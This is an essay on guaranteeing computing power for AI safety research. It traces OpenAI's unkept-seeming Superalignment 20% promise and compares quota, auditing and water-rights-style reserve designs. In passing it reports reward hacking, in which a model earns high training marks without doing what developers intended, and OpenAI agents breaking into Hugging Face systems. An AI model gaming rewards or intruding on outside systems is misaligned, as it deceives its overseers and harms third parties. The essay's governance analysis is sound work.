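In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem, over a period of four years. Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

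### What happened to the 20%

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the safety team's work said its compute budget never came close to the promised amount. According to these sources, OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Saunders (2024), a former employee, later told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

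*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more specific figure that The New Yorker published in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike reportedly complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

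OpenAI maintains that it kept its word. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked whether the company would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement's first paragraph linked the 20% directly to the new team, and the promise was about controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than safety in general.

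One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three interpretations the source considered possible, assuming OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
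| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The first interpretation would give the team four times as much compute as the others. Under the third, the 1% or 2% that the team reportedly received would have been roughly on schedule. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, even if the team never got what it had been led to expect. The amount also depended on how much compute OpenAI had secured by one date. Its compute has since grown so much that a fifth of what it had in 2023 is now about 1% of its total.

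A Colorado water right has a stated quantity and date and lets its holder make a call, which settles most of what this promise left open. Superalignment had no agreed unit or schedule, no guarantee about the type of chip and no place in line when a product team wanted the same machines. It could appeal only to the executives who were refusing its requests. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the one person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. He stopped working at the company after he voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had troubled the team from the start.

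### Reserves in late 2026

No company, law or international accord appears to guarantee safety researchers a fixed amount of computing power in late 2026, apart from what remains of OpenAI's promise. The evidence is indirect. Advocates were still campaigning for such a guarantee in November, when *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposed that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 169. The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares for safety research and for customers.

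The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is weak, because a reactor's containment building has a known purpose and nobody knows how much computing it would take to make an advanced AI system safe. But a trigger based on capability has an advantage over OpenAI's promise, because the quota would take effect as the danger grows instead of being tied to the stock of chips on one day in 2023.

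OpenAI has given safety work a form of priority without setting a quota. In August 2026, it was moving research to more secure machines after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It moved safety and alignment work first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Deep View reported that Altman said the slowdown had also redirected significant computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, but he gave no figure.

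Restricting one kind of work does not by itself free chips for safety. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where it could run. Over the next week, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. Some of the chips may have gone to safety research on other models, but the published figures don't include a separate total for that research.

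### What would qualify

A reserve needs a test for beneficial use. Some work would pass almost any test, such as checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because it uses chips to find a danger and adds little to what the model can do.

Training methods are harder to classify. OpenAI's plans for alignment include discouraging reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training without doing what its developers wanted. Reducing reward hacking makes a model both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves a model's capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases.

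Monitoring is also disputed because it could fill a safety quota by itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise. At that rate, a company that used 500 of its 1,000 units for monitored inference would use another 100 for monitoring. If monitoring counted, this would meet a 10% quota without any safety experiments.

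| Work | Dean and Larsen's approach | A broad definition of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can help build a weapon | Non-capabilities | Counts |
| Training a model not to cheat on its tasks | Capabilities | Counts |
| Monitoring customers for misuse | A separate category | Counts |
| Ordinary training under a new name | Capabilities | Should not count, but an auditor has to notice |

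The stricter approach seems better for a reserve. Research that improves companies' products needs less protection because they already have a commercial reason to pay for it. The drawback is that some valuable safety work, possibly including the methods most likely to reach models that people use, would have to compete for ordinary chips. A reserve would also need its own list of purposes, because Dean and Larsen's test only rules research out. Research on making chips run cooler, for example, might have no effect on capabilities, but it would not make AI safer.

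### Measuring the safety share

Anthropic has published one of the few direct estimates of how much compute goes to safety. For the week of 13 to 20 July, the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute.

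This figure covers a single week, and Anthropic itself decided which work to count. It also excludes the chips that serve customers. If a company used half its compute for research and development, 6% of that half would be 3% of the total. A quota must therefore specify what it is a percentage of. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

Dean and Larsen describe how regular reporting could work. A company would log every computing job with its owner, chip type, code and data, then use AI and human review to sort the jobs. Perhaps every two weeks, it would publish the totals and describe about 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the report. If a tenth of the computing in that category were mislabelled, the chance that all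 30 projects were correctly labelled would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Readers would detect the mislabelling only if they could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

The two researchers think their basic method could not withstand a determined effort to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. In their example of how a company currently allocates its compute, research without capability benefits takes only 4% of the total. If the 6% is also a share of total compute, the possible error would be larger than the amount an auditor was trying to measure.

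Outsiders have tried to estimate the safety share from publications instead. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He used a language model to classify each one, based on its title, as safety, capabilities or other work. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised him because the company has the strongest reputation for safety.

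Readers quickly found problems with the study. The collection missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Developers also rarely publish work that improves their best models, so safety can make up a large share of a company's publications even if the company does little safety research. DeepMind's share is low partly because it publishes a lot of other science. Finke himself says the study accurately measures something that may not bear on the real question. It counts a short post and a year-long project equally, and the titles don't indicate how many chips the work used.

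### Four ways to reserve 100 units

In the earlier example, A (400 units, 2027), B (350 units, 2028) and C (250 units, 2029) hold rights to all 1,000 units in a shared pool. Suppose the operator wants to provide 100 units for safety work. This section compares what four kinds of reserve would deliver. The first three copy instruments that governments have used to keep water in rivers, and the fourth copies Australia's proportional shares.

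| Design | Safety units from 1,000 | Safety units from 700 | What A, B and C get from 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New right dated 2030 | 0 | 0 | 400, 300, 0 |
| 100 units bought from A | 100 | 100 | 300, 300, 0 |
| Reserved right dated 2026 | 100 | 100 | 400, 200, 0 |
| 10% of capacity, taken first | 100 | 70 | 400, 230, 0 |

A company can create a new junior right without giving anything up, but the right provides no computing power while holders of older rights use everything they are entitled to. The company could announce such a right for its safety team in good faith, and the team would still have no chips to use.

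The purchased right works at both levels, and A gives up units only if somebody pays for them. An hour on one unit is worth $2 to A, so A would want at least $1.75 million to give up 100 units for a year. Safety research rarely earns money, so a government, a donor or the company's management would probably have to pay.

The reserved right is just as reliable, but the junior holders lose units without compensation. At full capacity, C drops from 250 units to 150, and since C's work is worth $6 per unit-hour, it loses $600 an hour. C could rent replacements from A, which would reduce the pool's total loss to $200 an hour, but C would still pay the rent. Announcing the reserve before C applied for its right would have been fairer, because C could have planned around it.

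A percentage share falls to 70 units in the shortage but rises to 150 if the centre expands to 1,500 units, while the purchased and reserved rights still deliver 100. An operator could combine the designs by promising safety work 100 units or 10% of capacity, whichever is greater. Safety work would then get 100 units in the shortage and 150 after the expansion. The other holders would bear more risk, and the operator would have to tell them so before they bought their rights.

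The operator can also reserve computing power for safety work with less disruption when the pool grows. Suppose it grants the junior safety right before it grants the 500 new units to D. The safety right then gets all 100 units at full capacity, and 50 if a shortage cuts the enlarged pool to 1,050. This leaves less for D, but D has not built anything yet.

The source of the computing power used for safety work may matter as much as the amount. If A runs a public service and C trains new models, buying from A takes units from customers, while a reserved right takes them from research that makes AI more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice for a period of very rapid AI progress. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new advance, but customers then wait longer for better models. In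 the model, if customers would gain enough from reaching the end of the period, it is better to take chips only from them. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capability research too.

In Gan's baseline case, extra safety work that takes chips from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by at most one percentage point. The model assumes that more safety computing leads to knowledge that reduces danger, so it can't show whether a reserve would work, only where the chips for a working reserve should come from. It gives some support to fixed shares. Among the constant shares Gan tested, one chosen before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does nearly as well as one chosen afterward, unless that research also advances capabilities.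 This exception is another reason to exclude mixed work from the reserve.

### Needs that come in bursts

A steady 100 units may suit a laboratory that runs small experiments all year, but much safety work comes in bursts. Testers are busiest just before a release. OpenAI once gave its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate new models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Windows Central. Accidents are even less predictable. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would be 1.6 million to 6 million chip-hours, or roughly two to seven years of output from a right to 100 chips.

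Suppose a safety team needs 20 units of computing power for ten months and 500 for the two months before a major release, an average of 100 over the year. If it is limited to 100 units at any one time, it can do only a third of its work, and 80 units are idle for ten months.

Forfeiture would make this worse. After four months, the team would have used about 7% of its yearly amount, and under the INCITE rules for supercomputers it could lose up to 30% of the rest just before needing it. The twelve-month rule suggested earlier is gentler, since the team uses its full 100 units at least once a year. But if releases were eighteen months apart, the team could lose 80 of its 100 units between them, which would give it a strong reason to run pointless tests in the quiet months.

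One remedy is to exempt safety compute from forfeiture, as American law does for water rights reserved with tribal land. The exemption protects the right when it goes unused, but it wastes the chips in the quiet months. It would also be hard to defend to C, which would have to turn away valuable work while 80 units sat idle.

Short leases with recall would deal with both problems. The safety team would keep its right and its priority date, and the operator would rent out whatever the team was not using. When the team needed the chips, it would recall them, as Google's managers already do with the spare chips they lend. The borrower would pay less than the usual rent but could run only work that can stop at short notice, such as training that regularly saves its progress.

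At $2.50 per unit-hour, renting out 80 units for ten months would earn about $1.46 million. This would pay for 400 extra units for the two busy months, if the price stayed the same and other holders were willing to rent out their chips. If the price doubled, it would pay for only 200. Leases would help most with planned work like release testing. A sudden emergency might come when chips are expensive, so the operator would need to promise extra capacity for it in advance. That promise could take a lot of capacity from other holders. If the safety team could take 500 units ahead of everyone else, A would still get 400 from the full pool, but B would get 100 and C nothing.

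Recall of leased chips has to be automatic to be of much use. If the safety team had to ask an executive to take chips back from a product group during a launch week, it would be in the same position as Superalignment was with its flex requests. Leased hours should also count as ordinary compute in any public report. Otherwise a company could claim a 10% safety share while leasing most of it to the people who train its next model.

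### Who should hold the right?

A safety team that can sell its right permanently may be pressured to do so. C's work is worth $6 per unit-hour, so C could pay up to about $5.3 million a year for 100 units. A university laboratory with a budget deficit would find such an offer hard to refuse. Inside a company, the executive who wants the chips could get them without paying, because that executive may also decide the safety team's salaries and promotions.

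Banning sales of reserved computing power would keep it in safety work, but it would also stop a team from giving up chips it no longer needs or exchanging old ones for new. A more flexible rule would allow short leases and exchanges but require outside approval for any permanent transfer. A sale to another safety group could get approval easily, while a sale for ordinary use would need a stronger reason because it would defeat the purpose of the reserve.

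The reserve could also belong to an independent body, as Colorado's instream flow rights belong to a state board rather than the anglers who benefit from them. The body would grant time to researchers inside and outside the company, collect rent on idle chips and object when the operator delivered too little computing time, all without needing management's permission. OpenAI's researchers had no such ally after Sutskever lost his influence.

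OpenAI and outside evaluators have begun to form some of the necessary relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models and safeguards from a secure environment on site. The pilot includes procedures for settling disputes, but an independent holder would also need the power to make the scheduling software release chips even when the company objects.

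An independent holder of the reserve, outside the company, may not know which experiments are worth running, and the company may hesitate to show it secret work. It could also be lobbied, as the Colorado board was when cities and western counties fought over control of the Shoshone call. An independent holder is probably most useful for large reserves in companies where safety and product teams compete openly. In a small public computing centre, a published schedule and an appeals committee might work nearly as well.

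### The case against a quota

Safety research may lack staff, time and access to models more than it lacks computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls investment in safety staff a rounding error compared with the money that companies spend on making AI more powerful. A company that gave a small team 20% of its chips might only get larger versions of the same experiments, while customers and other researchers went without those chips. A quota of chip-hours also wouldn't give more time to testers who have only a few days to examine a model, or give outside researchers the access they often need to models that companies keep secret.

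Separating safety work from the rest of a company could also make it less useful. After the Superalignment team broke up, OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the move, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Researchers who work beside the people training a model can influence it early, while a separate team with its own chips may produce papers that nobody applies. A reserve doesn't require a separate team, since the right to computing power could attach to approved projects anywhere in the company. But somebody would have to approve each project, and the limits on its use would be harder to enforce.

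A quota also measures effort rather than results. Managers under pressure to reach 10% could fill the reserve with large, easy jobs, and might then treat 10% as a ceiling. One commenter on Finke's study argues that no company's safety work could prevent a catastrophe and that safety teams mainly make it harder to shut the companies down. Few safety researchers would go that far, but a visible quota does risk reassuring the public without making AI any safer.

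Supporters of a quota can reply that the main limit on research is shifting from people to chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The Next Web reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research division was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. A team of 25 working at the higher rate for 250 days would use about $44 million of computing a year, not including model training. If a safety team can't pay for agents and a capabilities team can, the gap between them will widen even if they are the same size.

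OpenAI's Superalignment plan from the beginning was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its efforts. Opponents of a quota can object that people still do the hardest part. OpenAI found that agents do very little high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Extra agents might therefore produce more results than a small staff can check.

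The staffing objection is strongest against a large quota imposed at once, and it weakens as agents improve. A reserve could start at a few per cent of research compute and grow only when safety teams were using what they had on work an auditor accepted. Leasing out the idle part would limit the harm from an early mistake. The objection about access would remain, because an outside tester with 10,000 chips can't examine a model that its developer refuses to share.
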